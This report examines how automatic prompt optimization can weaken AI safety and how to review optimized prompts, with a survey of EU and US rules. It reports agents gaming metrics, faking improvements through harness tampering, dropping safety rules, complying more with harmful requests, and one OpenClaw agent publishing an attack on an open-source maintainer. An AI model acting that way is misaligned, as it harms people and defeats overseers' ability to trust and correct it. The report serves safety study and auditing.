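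The defense marks where each user's text begins and ends, so that the optimizer model can tell that text apart from real feedback. This halved peak compliance, and the average helpfulness score was as high as in the clean run. But compliance still reached twice its starting rate. The experiment used only one fixed form of false feedback, and someone who knew about the markers might find a way around them.

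A person who read the prompt from the false-feedback run would at least have noticed the damage, because the prompt included language about minimizing refusals. Most of the exploits in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments were also noticeable to a reader.

### How far to trust these numbers

Zhao and colleagues define the change as:

change = max(c₁, …, c₅₀) − c₀

Here c₀ is the compliance rate under the seed prompt, and the other terms are the rates after each step. The metric takes the maximum because nobody knows at which step a developer will stop. But a developer deploys only one prompt, which may not be the worst of the 50.

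Chance also inflates the maximum. If the true rate stayed at 7%, a measurement on 300 requests would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the highest of 50 independent measurements would be about 3 points too high. Every step used the same test requests, so the real bias is probably smaller. Chance can't explain a rise of 18 points, though it could account for some of the 7 points that remained after the defense. The −0.02 is more impressive than it looks, because it means all 50 prompts had lower compliance than the seed.

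The team's second measure, the share of steps at which compliance rose, is less useful because it ignores the size of each rise. It was 49% in the clean helpfulness run and 44% in the false-feedback run, even though compliance peaked six times higher in the false-feedback run.

A bigger limitation is that most runs used only harmful requests as training data. Few companies would optimize a general assistant on such data. In one run, 90% of the requests came from a mostly benign dataset, and false feedback still raised compliance by 0.10. No run combined a correctness score, honest feedback and ordinary traffic, which is the case most developers would want to know about. The reassuring helpfulness result might not hold on ordinary traffic either, since the optimizer model would see few harmful requests and might never write a safety rule.

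The test set also held only harmful requests, so it can't show whether a prompt made the model refuse everything more often. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that prompts can change how readily a model refuses without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates these two effects with the measure:

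d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

The function z converts a share to a position on the normal curve. A model that refuses 93% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 3.1, and so does a model that refuses 75% and 0.7%. The second model is just as good at telling the two kinds apart, but it answers more of both, including 25% of the harmful requests compared with the first model's 7%. Marchenko and Somov found the same pattern in prompts for labeling toxic comments.

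### When the tasks are harmless

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, came close to testing ordinary optimization. They studied skills, which are reusable written instructions that an agent retrieves for a task. An editor model revised the skills for 100 steps, while the weights and the system prompt stayed fixed. Only success on harmless tasks determined which revisions were kept. Averaged over five models and two benchmarks, success on those tasks rose by 9.6 points. On harmful tasks, the share of runs with an unsafe action rose by 4.9 points. All ten final sets of skills led to more unsafe actions than the initial sets.

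The skills contained nothing harmful. One agent refused to microwave a cellphone when it had no skills, but when given general advice on getting tasks done, it recognized the hazard and microwaved the phone anyway. The content of the skills mattered more than their length. Agents acted unsafely in 53.4% of runs with skills that matched the task, 43.4% with random skills and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length.

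Notes that agents write about their own past work can also make them less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on three benchmarks, using only notes from harmless tasks. Harmful requests succeeded more often with the notes in all 21 comparisons. On harmful browser tasks, the success rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When extra description of equal length in the system instructions replaced the notes, the rates were 38% and 17%. Adding notes about refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests.

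Some of this increase reflects greater competence rather than greater willingness to do harm. Some agents had failed at harmful tasks only because their output was malformed, and the notes fixed the format. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues judged this to be the main cause in 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe household cases, depending on the model, and in at most 17% of the browser cases.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) reports the largest drop in refusals. Its coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, summarized strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. Successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material raised refusals to only 66.9%.

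In another test by Shao and colleagues, an optimizer tuned a workflow for coding problems and settled on making three attempts and having a model choose one. A reviewer would see nothing wrong with this workflow, but refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In a case the researchers traced, the model chose the most detailed answer to a harmful request, which was also the most harmful one.

None of these studies optimized a system prompt, but GEPA's prompts are full of the same kind of procedural advice, so the effect probably extends to them. The effect may be easier to contain than to prevent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a program that checked each proposed action before execution reduced unsafe actions by 24 to 46 points, and the agents still did better on harmless tasks than they had without skills.

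### What happens to safety rules during a search

A search can also lose safety rules that were in the seed prompt. Suppose a rewrite adds a useful formatting tip and drops a line that forbids advice on drug doses. If no example involves drug doses, the score rises and the search keeps the rewrite. If the rule causes refusals that lower the score, the search will favor prompts without it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar mechanism as possible and notes that usefulness and safety don't have to conflict.

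Optimizer models also add safety rules that nobody requested. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) reprints a GEPA prompt that GPT-5 wrote for a task about following exact instructions. The prompt includes a section on refusing harmful requests, with instructions for refusing while still using the letter "b" five times. GPT-4.1 did something similar in Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues' clean run. These rules presumably come from the optimizer model's own safety training, so a team that switched to an optimizer model with weaker safety training might lose them without noticing.

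No published count seems to exist of how often optimizers delete safety rules, but some developers guard against it. The optimizer in *POaaS* (2026) rejects edits that remove explicit constraints. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own harness, meaning the code and instructions around the model. The paper warns that the agent may remove safety restrictions and recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines real runs of such agents. It reports edits that faked improvements or broke rules, such as those on authorization, and these edits often persisted in the versions that led to the best agent.

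Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used GEPA itself, in a game where the metric charges for a safety check. Two agents each choose from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Each agent can pay to look up the hazard in the other's list and post a warning. The score is:

score = 0.35 × side task + 0.15 × good choices + 0.50 × team success − 0.10 × lookups

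An agent that looks up the hazards has to skip the side task. If both agents do this and choose well, they score 0.55, but they would score 1.00 if they could choose well without looking anything up.

In the training episodes, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. GEPA's prompts for a model called Muse Spark 1.1 told the agents to take the option with the second-highest value. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while lookups fell from 51.1% of opportunities to 0.3%. When Malenfant removed the link between value and danger, success under these prompts fell to 12.5%. When the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one, success fell to zero. The original prompt scored 89.1% and 100% in those two versions of the game, respectively.

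With Claude Opus 4.8, three searches produced three prompts that all reached 100% team success. Under one prompt, the model looked up hazards every time and kept succeeding when the pattern changed, while under the other two it relied on the pattern as a shortcut and failed. The scoring formula favors the shortcut because it deducts points for lookups. Malenfant planted the pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how often searches produce such prompts in practice. The proposed remedy is to train on groups of episodes that look identical but have different hazards, so that no shortcut works on all of them.

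A developer can also require a prompt to meet a safety limit before it can be selected. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that screen out attacks. The goal is to find the prompt that lets through the most harmless requests while keeping the rate of missed attacks below a set limit. One of the paper's methods generates a pool of prompts and uses held-out data to put an upper bound on each one's miss rate. Among the prompts whose bound is under the limit, it picks the one that lets through the most harmless requests.

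Guaranteeing that a selected prompt stays within a limit on missed attacks takes more test data as the pool of candidate prompts grows. Suppose the limit is 5% and we want 95% confidence. A single prompt must catch all 59 of 59 test attacks to qualify. If there are 20 prompts and we divide the allowed 5% chance of a false guarantee equally among them, each must catch all 117 of 117. The guarantee covers only attacks like those in the test data.

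### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Some agents edit their standing instructions while in use, without an optimizer or a metric. OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, stores an agent's personality and behavioral guidelines in a text file, SOUL.md, and loads it at startup. *ASTELD* (2026) points out that an attacker who changes this file can persistently alter the agent's behavior.

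In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed it. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

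Shambaugh published the operator's copy of SOUL.md, the agent's editable persona file, in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God", includes the instruction "Don't stand down", and ends with an invitation for the agent to update it. It's unclear whether the agent wrote the combative lines, and the operator doesn't know when two of them appeared. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, and others read like a model's work. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. The 75% includes both the case where the operator wrote the file and the case where the agent had edited it. A history of changes to the file could have shown which was true.

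User feedback can suddenly make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembers its ratings. It behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its rate of unsafe answers had jumped because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. They measured this rate on only ten questions. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) also reports that initially well-behaved models drifted toward bad strategies when those strategies were rewarded.

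Restoring the old file may not undo such a change. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's self-description from cautious to decisive, let it build up memories from conversations with simulated users who kept asking for speed and confidence, and then restored the original text. A judge model rated the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 before the change, 7.0 after it and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two thirds of the shift remained. The test used only five tasks and one small model, and it didn't put an agent with the original self-description through the same conversations. Memories of those conversations might have made that agent more decisive too.

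## How can an optimized prompt be reviewed before deployment?

A reviewer can check an optimized prompt in seven steps, from recording its origin to repeating the tests whenever the model changes. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole sequence, so the evidence comes from studies of the individual steps.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record the origin | Narrow data, reused test questions, rules based on an early mistake | How the prompt behaves |
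| Read the changes | Copied answers, openly stated exploits, contradictions, deleted safety rules | Harmless-looking lines with large effects |
| Delete sections and retest | Sections that do or don't contribute to the score | Rules stated twice, sections that matter only together |
| Sanitize and retest | Gains that depend on suspicious text | Text that encourages cheating indirectly |
| Run held-out tests | Lucky scores, memorized questions | Artifacts that the whole benchmark shares |
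| Test behavior the metric never scored | Weaker refusals, privacy leaks, lost default qualities | Rare behavior, situations nobody thought to test |
| Repeat after every model update | Rules that no longer help or now do harm | Updates the provider doesn't announce |

### Recording where the prompt came from

The record should include the seed prompt, the examples and how the team divided them, the metric, the instructions to the optimizer model, and the exact versions of the optimizer and target models. It should also include the rejected candidates, which DSPy discards by default, because their number affects how much of the winning score could be luck.

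A reviewer can use earlier drafts to find where a bad rule came from. *Simplicity is Enough* describes an agent that looks up past insurance claims and must submit its answer through a tool. The optimizer model had no information about this requirement, and in several runs it added a rule to its first rewrite that the agent should return JSON, a structured text format. Later rewrites kept the rule, and the agent sometimes ran out of steps without submitting anything. When the researchers changed the software to force a final submission, the same prompt's test score rose from 80.2% to 94.4%. The rule looks like ordinary formatting advice in the finished prompt, but an engineer who knew how the agent submits answers could probably have spotted the mistake by comparing the first rewrite with the seed prompt.

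The system prompt is also only part of the text a model receives. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to their models. In the latest release of Claude Code they tested, the system prompt made up 13% of the request, and descriptions of the available tools made up 77%. One tool's description was longer than all of the agent's other instructions combined. Any of this text can contradict an optimized prompt or change its effect, so the record should include it.

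### How often developers explain prompt changes

Singhal and colleagues write that practitioners failed to document 78% of prompt changes in one study. The figure comes from *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), which covers 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source Python projects. Developers normally save a short message with each set of changes to their code. A language model searched the 931 messages saved with these changes and found that 204, or 21.9%, mentioned the prompt. The 78% figure for "undocumented" changes is the share of messages that did not mention it.

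That word is a little too strong, because a developer might have explained a change in a discussion thread that the researchers didn't check. But the 21.9% is a high estimate, because 142 of the 204 messages had only general descriptions such as "Update prompts". Only 62, or 6.7% of all the messages, gave any detail.

Paixão and colleagues searched more widely, reading the review comments and linked issues as well as the saved messages for 496 sets of changes in four open-source coding agents. This time 90% came with some reason, but only 48% had a reason for changing the instructions themselves. The other 42% explained only the accompanying software change, such as a new feature. Thirteen cited safety, including two of the 24 explained changes to rules about permissions and risky operations.

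The two studies cover different kinds of projects, so the higher figure may partly reflect better habits at the companies behind these agents. Neither study covers optimized prompts.

### Reading, deleting and sanitizing

An optimized prompt is easiest to review beside its seed, checking for deleted lines as well as added ones. A reviewer can also look for contradictions. Tafreshipour and colleagues had a model flag 205 possible cases in their collection, and two researchers confirmed 15 of them. One developer had changed a prompt to ask for code in chunks of 150 lines but left a request for "the next 400 lines" at the end.

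A sensible prompt can be no better than the prompt it was optimized from. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) optimized a prompt for deciding whether a statement is hearsay under US evidence law. The result was a careful six-step procedure that most reviewers would approve. The steps include checking whether there is a statement, whether someone made it outside court, and what it is supposed to prove. Accuracy on the validation set rose from 76% to 96%, but on 49 test questions the number of correct answers rose only from 35 to 36.

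A reviewer can find out which sections the score depends on by deleting sections and retesting. For a prompt with eight sections, testing the whole prompt, each section alone, and the prompt without each section takes 17 versions. Testing every combination would take 256, so reviewers will normally miss some interactions between sections. A rule stated in two places can also look useless, because when either copy is deleted, the other still applies.

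Sanitization reduced cheating in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments but sometimes left in text that encouraged it. The retest should measure what the developers want, since removing an exploit is expected to lower the flawed score. The sanitized text is a new prompt that the search never tested, so the remaining steps have to use it instead of the prompt the search selected.

### Comparing answers one by one

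Suppose two prompts each raise the number of correct answers by two. The first fixes two wrong answers and introduces no errors, while the second fixes ten but makes eight right answers wrong. Their average scores are the same, but the second could cause serious trouble if the eight new errors all concern, say, drug doses.

Mitra and Mahmud count these changes separately. A recovery is a wrong answer that becomes right, and a regression is a right answer that becomes wrong. From these they calculate:

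net change = recoveries − regressions

churn = recoveries + regressions

They ran their own optimizer, with GPT-5 writing the prompts, on five benchmarks and two target models. These are some of the changes on the test questions:

| Test | Target model | Recoveries | Regressions | Net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, 49 questions | GPT-4o mini | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 |
| Hearsay, 49 questions | GPT-4.1 Mini | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 |
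| IFBench, 42 questions | GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 |
| PUPA, 38 requests | GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 |
| MMLU, 393 questions in six subjects | GPT-4o mini | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 |

In the first row, accuracy fell by only 2 points, but more than a third of the answers changed between right and wrong. In five of the nine combinations of benchmark and model, churn was at least five times the net change.

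A reviewer can also use the counts to check whether a gain could be luck. If a prompt made no real difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to improve or worsen. A split at least as uneven as the 12 to 2 on IFBench would then happen about 1.3% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the 31 to 23 on MMLU about 34% of the time. The IFBench gain is therefore probably real, while the MMLU gain could easily be chance.

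Some answers change between runs of the same prompt. In one check on the 42 IFBench questions, rerunning an unchanged prompt changed one result, while an optimized prompt changed ten on the same model. On AIME, two runs of the same prompt solved four problems and then three. Reviewers should run the seed prompt at least twice to measure this noise, then read the regressions beyond what it explains.

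The optimizer model can also receive the list of changed answers. Mitra and Mahmud tried this on the hearsay task, with five runs per condition. The list reduced churn on the 25 training questions from 5.2 to 3.1 per round, but test accuracy fell by more than 5 points with or without it, so giving the optimizer the list doesn't replace human review.

### Keeping the test separate

An earlier version of Mitra and Mahmud's optimizer produced a higher-scoring prompt when its search included the test questions. On 64 hearsay questions, the seed prompt got 44 right. When the researchers kept these questions out of the search, the optimized prompt got 47 right (73.4%). When they gave the same questions to the optimizer model as feedback, the resulting prompt got 61 right (95.3%).

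They ran this comparison once, and it doesn't show whether the second prompt contained copied answers or just rules that happened to suit those questions. Either way, a team that reported 95.3% as its test result would badly mislead itself. The same problem can develop slowly if a team keeps rerunning the search because it dislikes the test score, which gradually turns the test set into a second validation set.

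Mitra and Mahmud's main experiments returned 17 edited prompts. Validation accuracy rose by 7.9 points on average and test accuracy by 5.2. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, three did slightly worse on the test.

A held-out test can still share the benchmark's artifacts, so some test questions should come from different topics or have a different mix of answers. The test should also use the full product. In *Simplicity is Enough*, a GEPA prompt for answering product questions scored 73.3%, compared with 83.7% for the original prompt. When the researchers forced the agent to submit an answer before it ran out of steps, the GEPA prompt scored 85.2% and the original scored 84.4%. Most of the apparent loss came from answers the agent never submitted, which a test of the model alone could have missed.

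### Testing what the metric never scored

A reviewer should list the qualities users rely on, such as refusing dangerous requests and protecting private information, and test the ones the metric didn't measure. Running the seed prompt on the same inputs shows whether the search caused a problem or the model already had it.

Many teams would have to write these tests first. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to test documented prompt changes in 101 projects, but only seven had suitable tests or sample inputs. In four of the seven, the model's output changed as the developer intended. In two it didn't change, and in one it changed in an unintended way.

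Rare behavior takes a lot of testing to rule out. If a prompt causes some bad behavior in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing none of it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures in 300 trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 bad conversations in every million. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

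The calculation also assumes that the checker detects every failure. If it detects only half, 300 trials with no detected failures support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%. Asking 30 questions ten times each doesn't count as 300 independent trials, because a model that answers a question well once will probably do so again.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a prompt makes the model flatter users who mention that they trust AI, and only one conversation in 500 includes such a remark. A random sample of 300 conversations has about a 55% chance of containing none. Writing 300 varied conversations with users who say they trust AI would be a much better test, but the reviewer has to suspect the problem first. Reading the prompt can help, because an odd reference to users' trust would suggest what to test.

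### When to repeat the review

A provider's model update is the clearest reason to repeat the tests, but other changes can matter as much. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) studies files of standing instructions that developers write for coding agents. It recommends reviewing these files after an agent makes an error, after related changes to the software, and at regular intervals. In the subset used to study maintenance, 40.4% of the files had only one recorded change, though that doesn't prove those files were out of date. The paper's recommendations are untested. One sensible recommendation is to establish that the instructions contributed to an error before adding a rule about it.

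The tools around a prompt can change suddenly. Paixão and colleagues found that one Claude Code release replaced 18 tool descriptions with one tool for finding other tools. The next release, a day later, restored them. Of the updates the researchers could measure, 29% changed the instructions or the tools. A team that reran its tests only after a new model came out would miss such changes.

Each rerun should include the seed prompt. If a newer model does as well with the seed as with the optimized prompt, the team can return to the shorter prompt that people wrote and understand.

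### Limits built into the search

Developers can also prevent an optimizer from producing some bad prompts. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* does this for a search that tends to leak answers. A writer model receives a vague question, its reference answer and a guideline, and writes a fuller prompt for another model to answer. The search improves the guideline, but it can easily raise the score by getting the writer to put the answer in the prompt.

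To prevent this, the program breaks texts into overlapping fragments of six characters and calculates:

leakage = answer fragments in the prompt but not in the question ÷ answer fragments not in the question

If an answer has 500 fragments that don't appear in the question, and the new prompt contains 150 of them, the leakage is 0.30. For each dataset, the researchers chose a limit between 0.2 and 0.45 that 99% of properly written prompts stayed under. The writer gets up to eight attempts, and if all of them exceed the limit, the program uses the original question.

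The limit doesn't catch paraphrased answers or bare conclusions such as "The best option is D", which are a tiny part of a long reference answer. The researchers banned a list of phrases that state such conclusions. They also asked a model to reconstruct the reference answers from the prompts. On math and medical questions, it did about as well as it did with ordinary, complete questions, which suggests little extra leakage. The main comparison left out coding, where prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini beat the full task descriptions by 10.6 points. The researchers attribute this gap to incomplete descriptions, but leaked details of the reference code could also explain it.

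A simpler control is to tell the optimizer model not to copy. Mitra and Mahmud's instructions, unlike GEPA's, forbid it to reuse the situation in any example it has seen, even with the names changed. *Simplicity is Enough* also discourages word-for-word reuse of training inputs, correct outputs and reasoning, but concedes that nothing forces the model to comply.

Mitra and Mahmud checked 19 prompts for runs of eight words that also appeared in the benchmark data. Sixteen had none, and the other three shared only a common math phrase or a pattern of true-or-false options. This check can't detect paraphrase. Mitra and Mahmud also didn't run the search without the ban, so we don't know how much the ban helped. Checking prompts after the search is still useful because it doesn't depend on the optimizer model following instructions.

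### How this compares with auditing weights

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how hard it is to find a problem hidden in a model's weights, which gives a baseline for judging what a readable prompt adds. The researchers trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior, succeeding if any guess was right.

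| Investigator's tools or type of model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Best tool, which has the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Models that were hardest to audit, averaged over all tools | 22.2% |

Tools that examined or altered the models' internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only text. Useful evidence also didn't always lead to the right answer. Some models cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. One tool found internal features related to programming contests in these models, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hardcoded results.

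These success rates mean an audit with no findings is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behavior, and the investigator would find it 35.5% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. After one audit that finds nothing, the chance only falls to about 6.7%. Repeating the audit may not help much, because the investigator finds some behaviors nearly every time and others almost never. With chat alone, it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one group of models it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16.

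If one of the behaviors in *AuditBench* came from a line in a prompt, such as an instruction to give only positive feedback to one company's researchers, a reviewer could find it in minutes. But *AuditBench* doesn't measure how much easier a behavior is to find in a prompt than in a trained model, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist discovery and didn't put the same behaviors in prompts. Biddulph and Carroll's comparison of GEPA with reinforcement learning is closer to a direct test, but some of its prompts caused frequent cheating without describing it.

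An investigator agent could help review prompts too, since reading an optimized prompt doesn't reveal habits the target model already had. The reviewer could run the agent on the model with the seed prompt and again with the optimized prompt. Problems that appear only in the second audit are probably due to the optimized prompt.

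## What rules apply to optimized prompts, and how do they compare with those for fine-tuning?

No law or official guideline seems to treat optimized prompts as a separate category. They fall under the rules for all system prompts, which mostly concern disclosure, and under rules that depend on what an AI product is for. The rules for fine-tuning are stricter, but in the European Union almost all fine-tuning by customers falls below the threshold at which they apply.

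In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) searched for policy documents that explicitly address system prompts and found only eight, from Australia, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU. The EU and US documents are the most detailed.

### The EU's compute test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A customer who modifies the model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. The Commission's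 indicator of a significant change is computing power:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If customers can't find out or estimate how much compute the original training took, they use a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the model has systemic risk.

For most models, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A prompt search doesn't update any parameters, so its compute counts as zero however much it changes the model's behavior. When deciding whether a model has systemic risk, the Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, such as compute spent generating private training data, even samples the developer later discarded. Someone could argue that the rollouts in a prompt search belong in that total too.

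It would make no practical difference if they did. By the formula in the Commission's annex, training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. Running a model takes about 2. Suppose each of the 6,871 rollouts in GEPA's HotpotQA run on Qwen3 8B processed 10,000 tokens. Leaving out the optimizer model's own calls, the search would have used:

6,871 × 10,000 × 2 × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations

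The lower of the two fallback thresholds is about 3.3 × 10²², or 30,000 times as much.

But ordinary fine-tuning also falls far below the threshold. Training the same model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a customer would need roughly 700 billion tokens to reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning won't turn a customer into a provider. A customer who does become one has to document only the modification, not the whole model.

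So the compute test exempts nearly every change that a customer is likely to make, not just prompt changes. This includes changes that take little compute but have large effects, such as the prompt searches that made a model comply with more harmful requests. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities and may revise the test. Its guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It set August 2, 2026 as the date it would start enforcing model providers' duties with fines.

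### When a prompt changes a high-risk system

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools and some medical devices. These rules are more likely to affect optimized prompts, because they depend on what a system is for and how it behaves. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a company that licenses a general chat system and sends it job applications with an engineered prompt template that makes the system return a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't changed the model's weights. Its legal position would be the same whether an engineer or an optimizer wrote the template.

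After a high-risk system goes on the market, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

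This definition doesn't mention compute or weights. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidance on it in June 2026, and CERRE suggested that the guidance list the kinds of change that might qualify. CERRE's list includes fine-tuning, under changes to the model, and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities", under changes to the system. The wording on system prompts is too narrow to cover many of the problems with optimized prompts. For example, a prompt that makes a hiring tool harsher on one group of applicants doesn't unlock a new capability, but CERRE's broader criteria would cover it because they include significant changes in bias and robustness.

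Under the Act's exception for systems that keep learning after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and covered them in the first assessment. A company that reruns an optimizer every week might try to use this exception by declaring its metric, data sources and limits at the start. Nobody seems to have argued publicly for or against treating a prompt search as continued learning. If regulators accepted that treatment, the limits would need to apply to the system's behavior, such as a maximum error rate for each group of applicants, because a description of the search doesn't show what rules the search will produce.

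Small changes can also add up. Suppose a provider treats a rise of 2 percentage points in the error rate as significant, and ten weekly updates each raise it by half a point. No single update would trigger a new assessment, but the total rise is 5 points. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial one, while noting the extra burden. Such checks would suit prompt optimizers, which can produce small edits much faster than people can. Each check should compare the current prompt with the one that was assessed, rather than with last week's.

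In another of CERRE's examples, one hospital system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide how sensitive its alarms should be. A routine update to the first system can make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second. A product that chains several prompts has the same weakness. If an optimizer rewrites the prompt that summarizes documents, the next prompt receives different summaries.

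The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that when a company tries out an updated version on some of its existing users, regulators could view this as either development or deployment of a modified system. The same uncertainty would apply to an optimizer that scores its drafts, possibly dozens in one run, on live conversations.

None of the high-risk rules apply yet. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the deadline is December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and August 2, 2028 for those covered by product regulation. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

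### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its passage on system prompts is in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. They agree to send the AI Office a report on each such model, including a description of how they intend it to behave. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, sets out the four things this description must contain:

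- the principles the model should follow
- how it should prioritize different principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse
- the system prompt

The Code therefore requires both kinds of specification: a statement of what the company wants and the text that the model runs on. Chan notes that a company might try to submit its system prompt as the whole description. That could be at least partly reasonable for a handwritten prompt. For example, the prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok 4 forbids help with cyberattacks, presumably because someone at xAI wanted that. An optimized prompt would be a poor substitute for a statement of what the company wants, because its rules were chosen for their effect on a score.

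The Code doesn't specify which system prompt a company must submit when it uses a model in several products. Chan argues the company must submit the prompts for all of its own products that use the model, since a safety instruction may appear in one product's prompt but not in another's. But the requirement probably doesn't extend to customers' prompts, which the company can't foresee. A business that optimizes a prompt for its own support agent built on another company's model would then have nothing to report under the Code.

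Neumann and colleagues criticize the Code for not requiring version numbers, a change log or a new evaluation when a system prompt changes. Chan reads the Code somewhat more strictly. Because it defines a system prompt as text that the model receives before a conversation begins, the text a company submits has to match what it is using. The AI Office could ask whether the submitted prompts are up to date, compare them with prompts that outsiders have extracted from the products, and request documents on how the company prevents unauthorized changes. These checks would help, but they don't replace a log, because an official could confirm that the submitted prompt is current without learning that an optimizer had replaced it six times since the last safety test.

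### Buying AI for the US government

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which limits federal agencies to buying language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Federal Register, 2025). Vendors can show that they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. Officials must, where practicable, avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights. A vendor is therefore more likely to have to show an agency a prompt than weights, but it can keep the prompt private by offering other evidence instead.

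The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also request a second tier of information, which includes system prompts, if their planned use calls for it. For vendors that resell another company's model, one item in that tier lists system prompts together with fine-tuning, filters, and content moderation. This is the closest any of these documents comes to treating changes to prompts and weights alike.

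The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter on the subject in May.

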